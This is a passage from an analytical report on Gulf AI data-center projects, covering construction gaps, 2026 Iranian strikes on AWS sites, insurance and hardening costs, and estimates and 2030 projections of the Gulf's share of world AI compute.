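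Nexithon Technologies concludes that Saudi Arabia has a greater shortage of timely power connections than of chip announcements. That may be true, but it still makes sense to spend on the grid before buying chips. The grid loan is only about 1 percent of the cost of a gigawatt data center, and a substation keeps its value while the owner waits for chips. GPUs bought before power is available lose value every month.

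### Qatar, the smaller Gulf states and Israel

Qatar has permission to buy far more chips than it can yet house. The 300,000 chips it may buy would need about 600 MW if they were GB300s, including 200 MW for Qai, its sovereign wealth fund's AI company. At Abu Dhabi's pace of 18 months per building, Qatar would have to start construction by mid-2027 to use the whole allowance before it expires at the end of 2028.

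Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman add little to the region's total. Bahrain has an Amazon cloud site, and Kuwait has so far mattered more as an investor than as a site for data centers. None of the three has a published chip agreement with Washington like Qatar's.

Israel, which is outside the Gulf count, has a plan of similar size to Qatar's. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia's partners set out plans to use more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs there by 2030. If all were GB300s, they would need about 400 MW and provide roughly 500,000 H100e, twice as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE, and newer models would provide more.

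### Chips delivered so far

Nobody has published a count of the advanced chips in the Gulf. The UAE confirmed a first delivery in May 2026 but did not give its size. BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the country in autumn 2025. Each billion dollars would buy about 20,000 GB300s with their servers and networking, a fifth of what the first phase of Stargate UAE needs.

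The UAE's largest buyers stopped needing licenses in July 2026, so licenses no longer give even a rough guide to how many chips they receive. Finished buildings are not much better evidence, because an owner can leave halls empty for months while it waits for equipment or a customer. The best public sign of a large delivery would be a statement from OpenAI or Oracle that the computers are working. In Saudi Arabia, the working B300 cluster proves that some chips have arrived, probably no more than 6,000 of that model.

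### The gap between announcements and working computers

The table lists the main sites and deployments. A dash means there is no firm public information on that point. The columns have no totals because some rows overlap. For example, Humain may put its Vera Rubin systems into one of the sites listed separately.

| Site or deployment | Owner or developer | User | Announced | Under construction | Operational | Expected | Evidence |
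|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Khazna | OpenAI | 200 MW | 200 MW, built and in testing | None confirmed | Around the end of 2026 | Company statements; satellite image from November 2025 |
| Stargate UAE, remaining buildings | Khazna | OpenAI | 800 MW | Mobilization beginning | 0 | 2028 or early 2029 | Company statements; estimate from Epoch AI's method |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | G42 | – | 4,000 MW | – | 0 | – | Government announcement; press interviews |
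| Ajman | Khazna | – | 100 MW | 100 MW, built and nearing handover | None confirmed | December 2026 | Company statements; satellite images |
| Microsoft expansion in the UAE | Khazna | Microsoft | 200 MW | – | – | – | Company statement |
| Al-Ain | Centix | – | 200 MW | 0 | 0 | – | Framework agreement |
| Humain cloud | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies | 34 MW | – | Probably 14 MW or less | Mid-2027 | Company statements |
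| Vera Rubin systems for a US customer | Humain | – | 50 MW | – | 0 | June 2027 | Press report of a plan |
| Oxagon | Humain and DataVolt | Nebius, first customer | 1,500 MW | 100 MW | 0 | – | Trade press |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | Humain | – | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | 0 | 0 | – | Tender |
| xAI data center | Humain and xAI | xAI | 500 MW | None confirmed | None confirmed | – | Company announcement |
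| Amazon AI Zone, Riyadh | Amazon and Humain | Amazon's customers | about 300 MW, from 150,000 GPUs | – | – | – | Company announcement |

For an overall comparison, it is safer to use Humain's 2030 target than to add up its individual projects. The UAE's listed plans come to 5.5 GW, of which the 5 GW campus has no completion date. With Humain's 1.9 GW, the total is 7.4 GW:

finished buildings: 300 MW ÷ 7,400 MW ≈ 4 percent

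confirmed AI capacity in use: at most 14 MW ÷ 7,400 MW ≈ 0.2 percent

The second figure leaves out an unknown number of AI chips in older cloud data centers. It could also rise more than twentyfold within months if Khazna's buildings open fully equipped. The first figure is a better measure of how much the region has built since 2024. Most of the plans are also less than two years old, and a gigawatt data center takes longer than that to build almost anywhere.

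Some of the gap between announced and built capacity comes from the way companies announce it. They give the largest number a site might reach, often with the words "up to", and partners then announce their own shares separately. Construction delays also contribute. The Ajman building was about a year late, even though it needed less than a gigawatt of power and had no reported land dispute.

Chip approvals also cause delays, because a company may hesitate to finish data halls before it has permission to install the chips. Humain still needs licenses. G42 needs to keep its approved status beyond April 2027, and Hancock cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake in the company to American companies. Mohammed Soliman, by then an adviser at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told her that Gulf companies could keep their access to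 chips by bringing in outside capital and possibly American majority owners. A sale might solve G42's export problem, but Abu Dhabi would give up control of its main AI company.

Money is a tighter limit in Saudi Arabia than in Abu Dhabi. The PIF has told its companies to rely less on state funds, and Humain hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that investors would then be buying into a company that still had most of its construction spending ahead of it. Lenders and shareholders will want to see signed customers before they put money in, but customers often want to see a working site first. To create some of the demand itself, Humain plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom.

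The owner of a delayed data center can partly make up for the delay by installing newer chips. Humain's first big cluster was supposed to use GB300s, and most of the GPUs in its October 2026 plan are from the next generation. But the delay still sets the owner back relative to the rest of the world, which is installing the new chips too.

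## War and the physical risk to Gulf data centers

War could destroy computers already installed in Gulf data centers. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data center research group, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran has since attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. It has also threatened Stargate UAE, though there are no reports of a hit there.

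### What Iran hit and what it claimed

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that a fire or flood in one zone leaves the others running. The UAE region had three. AWS first reported that "objects" had struck one zone at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media. Two of the three zones went down, and about 60 services failed. Drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting did more damage.

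The table separates the evidence from outside Iran from the claims of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

| Date in 2026 | Site | Weapon | Evidence from outside Iran | IRGC claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two AWS data centers, UAE | Drones | AWS confirmed direct hits | Responsibility for the attack |
| March 1 | AWS data center, Bahrain | Drone landing nearby | AWS confirmed damage | Chosen for Amazon's support of the US military |
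| Late March | AWS, Bahrain | Not stated | Amazon reported a new disruption caused by the war | – |
| April 1 | Site of the telecom company Batelco that hosts AWS equipment, Bahrain | Not stated | Press reports of damage; no comment from Amazon | Destroyed |
| July 21 | AWS sites in Zallaq and Askar, Bahrain | Cruise missiles, by Iran's account | Satellite images show damage | Destroyed |

Iran seems to have exaggerated real attacks rather than invented them. In early April the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain (Xinhua, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). In July it said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles, a claim that nobody could verify at the time, according to Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The first claim was false unless the IRGC meant different buildings.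 But OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* notes that, a week after the July attack, independent images from a European satellite showed damage at both sites. The images are too coarse to show whether the servers inside still worked. Batelco runs the Askar site, so some of the damage there may date from April.

Gulf governments' statements need similar caution. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones. Amazon's notices to its customers are better evidence, because the company kept reporting bad news even though it had good reason to hope for a quick repair.

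On September 15, 198 days after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in the first UAE zone to be hit. Its Bahrain region had damage in several zones and was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had already restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS said it was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no completion date.

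The war has also stopped and restarted. An interim deal took effect on June 18, but within weeks President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and the United States bombed Iran for ten nights in a row (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). A second truce was in place by August, but neither pause had led to a lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). By early September the two sides were exchanging strikes again. Data centers are built to last for decades, so anyone planning one has to assume that there could be another round of fighting.

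### Why a large campus is hard to protect

Abu Dhabi and Bahrain are both roughly 250 kilometers from the Iranian mainland, which a ballistic missile covers in minutes. The original plan for the UAE–US campus put 5 GW on a single 26-square-kilometer site. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters. It could hardly have stayed secret, since commercial satellites photograph the site.

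The campus is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted. Missiles aimed at the base could hit the campus, though the base's air defenses may also cover it.

An attacker could stop the chips by hitting the cooling fans, generators or substation, which are all outdoors. The racks must shut down quickly if their cooling fails. Losing one of Stargate UAE's four planned gas turbines would remove about a quarter of the site's own power supply, possibly for years, given the wait for new turbines. Putting the servers underground would still leave the cooling equipment exposed, because it has to release more than a gigawatt of heat into the open air.

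The site's cables and supply routes are also exposed. Gulf data centers reach most foreign users through undersea cables, many of which pass through the Strait of Hormuz or the Red Sea. Microsoft warned its cloud customers of slower connections after cable cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025. Training could continue through such a break, but a chatbot for European users would slow down or fail. Repair ships may be unable to work in a war zone.

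Chips are light enough to fly in, and the first batch for the UAE arrived in May, during the war, according to *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’* (Hussain). Transformers, turbines and cooling plants usually come by sea, and the main ports of Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait are all inside the Strait of Hormuz. Tankers sailed through the strait again in June, but traffic had plunged by July 10 (Nurmamat, 2026, *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures*). Even if the ceasefire had held, mines, transit fees and damaged infrastructure would have slowed the recovery, according to *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* (Council on Foreign Relations). Saudi Arabia is better placed because Humain's campus at Oxagon is on the Red Sea.

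Iran can also argue that these sites are military targets. Early in the war, the IRGC published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that one data center can hold both military and commercial data. The Emirati armed forces can get American chips without a license, which makes it harder to present the UAE's AI sites as purely civilian.

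But Iran may strike a data center for reasons unrelated to the work done there. In July the IRGC described its attack in Bahrain as retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). A tenant that refuses all military work could therefore still be at risk.

### Air defense, concrete and distance

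Three of Reuters' sources said that planners were adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the Abu Dhabi campus. Jamming works best against drones that depend on satellite navigation or a radio link. Interceptors can stop most of what gets past it, but a data center needs them to stop nearly everything. Suppose Iran sends 20 drones and the defenders shoot down each one with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is:

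1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the defenders would have to stop 99.7 percent of the drones. Missiles are even harder to stop. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported in July that Iran was using more cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and might have missiles that can maneuver on their final approach. The small bombs could wreck a field of cooling fans, though they may do little damage to a thick roof.

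Experts disagree about how much reinforcing the buildings would help. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that little can be done to harden data centers, which are in effect giant warehouses. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, cite an estimate from Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, that walls and protection for servers would add 5 to 7 percent to the cost. Both views may be right, because panels can stop fragments from a near miss, like the one in Bahrain in March, but a cruise missile is much harder to stop. Emirati officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The country's mountains are in the north and northeast, far from the Abu Dhabi campus.

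Spreading the 5 GW over several sites would limit the loss from any one attack and hardly affect inference. Five sites of 1 GW would each still be large enough for frontier training. But every site would need its own air defenses and power connection, and distance within one small country offers limited protection. Iran disabled two of AWS's UAE zones on the same day, even though AWS had separated them. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* draws the same conclusion from the lost data.

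Backup in another region protects data much better than it protects AI computing. OpenAI could store copies of a model's weights on several continents for almost nothing, but it could not keep 250,000 H100 equivalents idle in Texas in case the Abu Dhabi site failed. Justin Copie, whose company is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is. Foreign backup is also awkward for Gulf ministries and banks that chose a local site to keep their data in the country.

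### Who pays for a destroyed data center

Property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients were having second thoughts about their projects. Companies that find insurance still bear some of the risk.

By a rough calculation, insurance premiums could exceed what a data center saves through cheaper Gulf electricity. DW puts the number of data centers operating in the UAE at between 35 and 58, and Iran is known to have hit two, or 3 to 6 percent. An insurer that expected one such war every five years and a total loss at each site hit would need to charge about 1 percent of the insured value a year to break even. For a fully equipped gigawatt, worth $38 billion, that is $380 million a year, at least twice the potential savings on electricity.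 The true figure could be lower, since most hits would destroy only part of a site, or much higher, since a famous American AI campus is a more attractive target than the average data center.

Gulf governments could cover the losses themselves. A sovereign wealth fund could absorb the loss of a 100 MW building, about $3.8 billion including its chips, and might agree to do so to keep an American tenant. But the same war could destroy the building and block the oil exports that fund the guarantee. Alexander points out that higher oil prices might leave some Gulf states better off, and that their funds also earn cash from existing investments. No guarantee would replace the lost computing time, though, which an AI developer may care about more than the money.

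### How companies and investors reacted

Few companies have said that the war changed their plans. In June, speakers at a technology forum predicted that major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs (2026), *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). In October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's AI plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs (2026), *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia announced an 84 MW expansion with Humain the same month, which fits her statement. But Nvidia sells chips and loses little if a missile hits them later, while the companies that own or rent the buildings have more at stake.

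OpenAI is the most important of these, and its position is unclear. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story on MSN, reported in mid-September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, and Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand. The war may not be the reason for the delay, because OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries, according to Fattah and colleagues. Even so, the lack of a signed tenant a few months before the first phase is due to open is a warning sign that outweighs the companies' reassurances.

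Other companies went ahead, sometimes on a small scale. Amazon said in September that it would make up to 50 MW available in its Riyadh AI Zone by 2028, about a sixth of the power needed for the 150,000 GPUs it had announced. Microsoft confirmed that it would open its Saudi cloud region in November. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but international ones were split, with some waiting to see what happened. The war has not cut the Gulf off from capital, since Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund in July, although the fund can invest in safer places.

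Alexander finished a broadly optimistic paper on Gulf AI in late February, just before the war, then added a section on the new risks. He still expects the region to be prominent in AI. He lists advantages including leadership, capital, cheap power and location, most of which the war has left in place. He does not list physical safety, perhaps because investors had long taken it for granted. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, published on July 16, Soliman (2026) argued against moving AI work elsewhere. Five days later, Iran claimed its missile attack on Amazon's sites in Bahrain.

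The clearest change of plan is that the UAE is reconsidering the single campus, and the cost of that change will depend mostly on how long it delays construction. Hardening would add 5 to 7 percent to costs, or between $60 million and $270 million for a 100 MW site, depending on whether the percentage applies to the building alone or to the chips as well. In the Carnegie model, the UAE would keep its lead over the United States despite that expense, but would lose it if a redesign caused a six-month delay.

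## The Gulf's share of the world's AI compute today

The Gulf states probably hold at most about 1 percent of the world's AI compute, although a widely repeated ranking put the UAE second only to the United States. Researchers estimate a country's share from customs records, lists of known data centers or the accounts of the companies that own the chips. These methods count different things, and all of them work better for the United States than for a small region that is only starting to install chips in its data centers.

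### The world total

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute by adding up the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. The total therefore includes chips still in a warehouse or a half-finished building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases this estimate mainly on company earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and press reports.

In January 2026 Epoch AI put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. Its later figures imply more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27 percent of the compute then deployed. Dividing each number by its share gives the total:

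end of 2025: 5 million ÷ 0.25 = 20 million H100e

July 2026: 12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million H100e

Any national share therefore needs a date, since the same chips' share of the world total halved between the end of 2025 and July 2026. If both totals kept growing 2.5 times a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate for chip sales, the world had between 47 million and 63 million H100e in early December 2026, with a midpoint of 55 million.

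### What customs records show

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI introduced its AI Chip Imports explorer, which estimates where the world's AI chips are. It combines customs records from many countries with data on domestic production, because chips that Huawei makes and sells in China never cross a border. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and connections, so researchers can trace the chips from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

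| Destination | Share of AI compute since 2022 |
|---|---|
| United States | 72 percent |
| China, including chips it makes itself | about 10 percent |
| All other countries, by subtraction | about 18 percent |

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Israel share that last 18 percent with all of Europe, Japan, India, Southeast Asia and everyone else, so the Gulf's true share must be far lower. The combined share is also falling. 何 reports that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so if China still got about a tenth, only 12 percent was left for other countries.

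The Gulf's share of the world's AI computing power should be larger than its share of AI chips, since most of what it is now buying is Nvidia's newest equipment. China, by contrast, has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

Customs records are much less reliable for a trading hub than for a large final market. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that trade statistics record products crossing borders, which can produce puzzling results. South Korea, for example, is one of the most important chipmaking countries, yet it imports more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there. A server shipped through Dubai to India or Kenya could first appear as an Emirati import, and researchers can subtract it only if someone declares the onward shipment.

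The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records shows how large this error can be. Anyone relying on Malaysia's export records alone would have assumed that $3.2 billion of servers were still there. At the price of GB300 systems, that sum buys about 64,000 chips, or 160,000 H100e. This is very small compared with the American total, but nearly two thirds of what the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold.

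Customs records also don't show what happens to a server after it arrives. Chips that Microsoft imports into Abu Dhabi for its own use count toward the UAE's total, as G42's do. Any AI servers that Iranian drones destroyed in Amazon's data centers in March would also count, unless someone subtracted them manually.

### Lists of known data centers

Researchers can also look for AI clusters one at a time and record each one's location, power and chip types. This avoids the problem of re-exports, because a cluster stays where it is, but it leaves out most of the world's compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's cluster dataset, estimates that the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The more recent list of very large sites covers 27 percent.

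Coverage depends heavily on what companies publicize. Gulf developers announce their sites with heads of state present, while Chinese operators often disclose little. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's figures for China as a lower bound.

A list of this kind can include clusters that do not exist yet. Federal Reserve staff charted existing clusters separately from those planned through 2030. The distinction matters much more for the Gulf than for a country whose clusters are mostly finished, because companies have yet to build most of the capacity they have announced in the Gulf.

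### The ranking that put the UAE second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* adds up each country's computing power from 746 clusters in Epoch AI's dataset. The UAE ranks second with 23.1 million H100e and Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million. The table gives TRG's figures for six of its top ten countries and two ratios calculated from them.

| Country | H100e | Power | H100e per MW | AI chips | H100e per chip |
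|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 19,800 MW | 2,000 | – | – |
| UAE | 23.1 million | 6,400 MW | 3,600 | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 2,400 MW | 3,000 | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million | 2,000 MW | 1,200 | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1,100 MW | 1,100 | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 0.4 million | 289 MW | 1,400 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

The UAE's total cannot be a count of working computers, because it is larger than the whole world's stock at the end of 2025, whether that was Epoch AI's figure of more than 15 million H100e or the later figure of 20 million. The totals for the top ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, about four times the later figure.

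The other columns suggest where the extra compute came from. A GB300 has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 188,000 chips could provide at most half a million H100e, not 23 million. The dataset most likely had a planned capacity for the biggest Emirati sites but no number of chips, so those sites raised the compute total but not the chip total. The ranking also implies 3,600 H100e per megawatt, which would require chips that nobody could buy in 2025. Stargate UAE's first phase should get about 1,300.

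Electricity use also rules it out. Running 6.4 GW all year would take 56 TWh, but all the data centers in the UAE together used about 3 TWh in 2025.

TRG's totals make sense only if they include planned clusters, and TRG did not say it had left them out. It may also have counted some buildings more than once. The 5 GW campus, the 1 GW Stargate cluster inside it and that cluster's 200 MW first phase add up to 6.2 GW, close to TRG's total for the country, though this could be a coincidence.

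Counting plans distorted TRG's whole ranking, because some countries publish their plans and others don't. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have 38 percent of the top ten's compute in the ranking, and China has 0.5 percent. But Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times TRG's figure for the country, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. TRG in effect compared the Gulf's plans for around 2030 with an incomplete count of what China had already built. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

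### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI compute from the same sales totals it uses to estimate the world stock. It divides the chips among their buyers using financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

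That leaves about 24 percent for all other owners, including G42, Humain, xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and governments and businesses in the rest of the world. The estimates are uncertain even for the largest owners. Google's own chips, which it designs and mostly keeps, came to almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million difference is several times as much compute as all the finished buildings in the Gulf could hold.

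Ownership estimates assign chips to the owner's country, not the country where they are installed. Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi count toward the American 71 percent, and if Humain bought chips for a data center in Texas, they would count as Saudi. Rented chips also count toward their owner, so the Chinese figure leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

The two estimates also differ for China, whose share is about 10 percent in the import data and 5 percent in the ownership data. Smuggling probably explains much of the gap, since the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the ownership figure of 1.16 million gives 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million in the world at the end of 2025.

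*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) applies the same distinction between owners and places to the entire AI supply chain, which it divides into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, and Vietnam's territory hosts four. The Gulf resembles Vietnam, because foreign companies will own much of the computing planned for its territory. According to the report, neither ownership nor location gives a government control by itself.

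### Compute in the Gulf

No method gives a reliable figure for the region's compute. The best available estimate comes from its buildings, since few places in the Gulf can hold large numbers of chips. Khazna's three new buildings in the UAE could hold 379,000 H100e if filled with GB300s, but nobody has said how many chips are inside. Humain's working cluster has about 15,000 H100e.

The AI compute in older data centers is harder to estimate. Those in the UAE used an average of about 340 MW in 2025, and Saudi Arabia's had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026. Both figures cover all kinds of computing. US licensing kept most advanced chips out of these buildings from late 2023, so the table is based on a guess that AI chips account for only 3 to 12 percent of the combined 800 MW or so, at about 1,000 H100e per megawatt.

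| H100e in the Gulf, early December 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazna's three new buildings | 0 | 190,000 | 379,000 |
| Humain's cluster | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| AI chips in older data centers | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 255,000 | 494,000 |
| World stock | 63 million | 55 million | 47 million |
| Gulf share | 0.06 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.1 percent |

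The middle column assumes that half the chips for the new buildings have arrived. This is reasonably consistent with the US licenses of autumn 2025, which covered several billion dollars' worth of chips, since $3 billion would buy about 150,000 H100e. However, the licensed chips may have gone to other buildings or may not have been delivered yet.

The estimates in the high column could be too low if American companies have filled older data halls with AI chips without announcing it since July, when they stopped needing licenses. But the Gulf would need more than a million H100e to reach 2 percent of the world total, and no known buildings there have enough power for that many.

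For comparison, the 200,000 GPUs planned for Israel by 2030 would be about 0.9 percent of today's world stock if all of them were GB300s and already running.

### Compute that Gulf companies own or use

The share that Gulf companies own is smaller, and it depends mostly on whether G42 or Oracle buys the chips for Stargate UAE. If G42 owns them and half have arrived, G42 and Humain together have about 140,000 H100e, or 0.3 percent of the world's compute. If American companies own the chips in all three new buildings, Gulf companies' share is probably below 0.1 percent. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic add nothing to either figure, because a minority shareholder doesn't own the company's computers, and both labs rent most of their chips.

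Nobody publishes figures on AI compute use by country. OpenAI is due to be the main user of Stargate UAE, so Gulf organizations likely direct the use of a smaller share of the world's compute than is located in the Gulf. But they can rent chips abroad, and people in the Gulf use chatbots that run in America or Europe. The six Gulf states have about 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. If their people used AI as much as the world average, they would account for about 0.7 percent of the computing that answers users' requests, which is probably a larger share than the Gulf hosts.

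The best estimate for early December 2026 is that about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute is located in the Gulf, most of it in the UAE. The plausible range is 0.1 to 1 percent. Only Humain's 15,000 H100e, or 0.03 percent of the world total, are in a large new AI cluster known to be working. If Khazna's three buildings were full today, the Gulf's share would be about 0.8 percent.

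## Projections of the Gulf's share in 2030

The Gulf states will probably host between 1 and 2 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030, up from about 0.5 percent today. Their share will stay near 0.5 percent if most of their projects stall, and could reach 4 to 6 percent if they finish everything they have announced. Published forecasts vary even more, partly because forecasters disagree about how much compute the rest of the world will have.

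A share is a fraction:

Gulf share = AI capacity in the Gulf ÷ AI capacity in the world

A few decisions will determine how much compute the Gulf has in 2030: whether OpenAI signs a lease in Abu Dhabi, whether BIS keeps G42 on its approved list, and whether Iran attacks again. Any of these could add or remove a gigawatt. World compute depends on how many chips a few factories can make and how much hundreds of companies will spend on them. Gulf buyers barely affect the world total because chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum (Europe 2031, *Compute Forecast*, 2026), and chips that don't go to Abu Dhabi will go to Texas or Norway instead.

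### World totals from 100 to 435 gigawatts

The highest of the main forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2025 it expected the world's AI compute to reach 435 GW by 2030, according to Europe 2031. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as many. The amount of new computing power would therefore grow about 2.2-fold each year, bringing the world's stock to 100 million H100e and 62 GW by the end of 2027.

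Dean thought the main limits on chip output through 2027 would be advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. After that, in Dean's projection, AI chips would take up so much of TSMC's best production lines that growth in output would slow from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25.

Those rates lead to less than 435 GW. Dean puts 2027 production at 60 million H100e. If production then grows by a factor of 1.7 a year (1.35 × 1.25), the stock reaches about 660 million H100e at the end of 2030. At Dean's 2027 figure of 550 watts per H100e, that stock would need about 360 GW, or less if efficiency keeps improving. The AI Futures Project has since cut its forecast to 300 GW by 2030, according to an early draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

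Europe 2031, a scenario by Daan Juijn and seven co-authors about Europe's place in AI, projects 370 GW of AI compute by 2031, a year later than most forecasts. It starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that the yearly growth factor falls from 2.2 to 1.25. The main reason is a shortage of EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. The scenario projects about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity went to AI, the total would be 390 to 430 GW.

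This calculation shows that 370 GW is possible, but not that anyone will pay for it. The one-half share is also a bold assumption, since Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's advanced production lines in 2023.

Other forecasts are much lower. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) suggests the world's compute needs could reach 200 GW by 2030. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) puts installed AI capacity at around 100 GW by 2030, based on projected chip shipments and prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of more than 100 GW.

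Spending can be used to check these totals. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computer power costs about $38 billion. The world totals seem to include cooling. If cooling and other overhead add 30 percent to the computers' power, a gigawatt of total power would cost about $30 billion. The table starts from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026.

| World total at the end of 2030 | New capacity over five years | Average spending per year |
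|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 70 GW | $0.4 trillion |
| 200 GW | 170 GW | $1.0 trillion |
| 300 GW | 270 GW | $1.6 trillion |
| 435 GW | 405 GW | $2.4 trillion |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that AI capital spending will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. If spending stayed at that rate, the world would reach about 200 GW. For the total to be only 100 GW, spending would soon have to fall by more than half. An average of $1.6 trillion a year is plausible, since the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. But Epoch AI warns that such growth is not guaranteed after 2026, when AI spending will already equal almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The table leaves out the cost of replacing old chips, so each total would cost somewhat more than shown.

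The most likely range is therefore 200 to 300 GW, though limited electricity supply could keep the world total below it. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the International Energy Agency sees power grids barely keeping up with AI data centers. A doubling of power demand would be far slower growth than the more than tenfold increase in Europe 2031.

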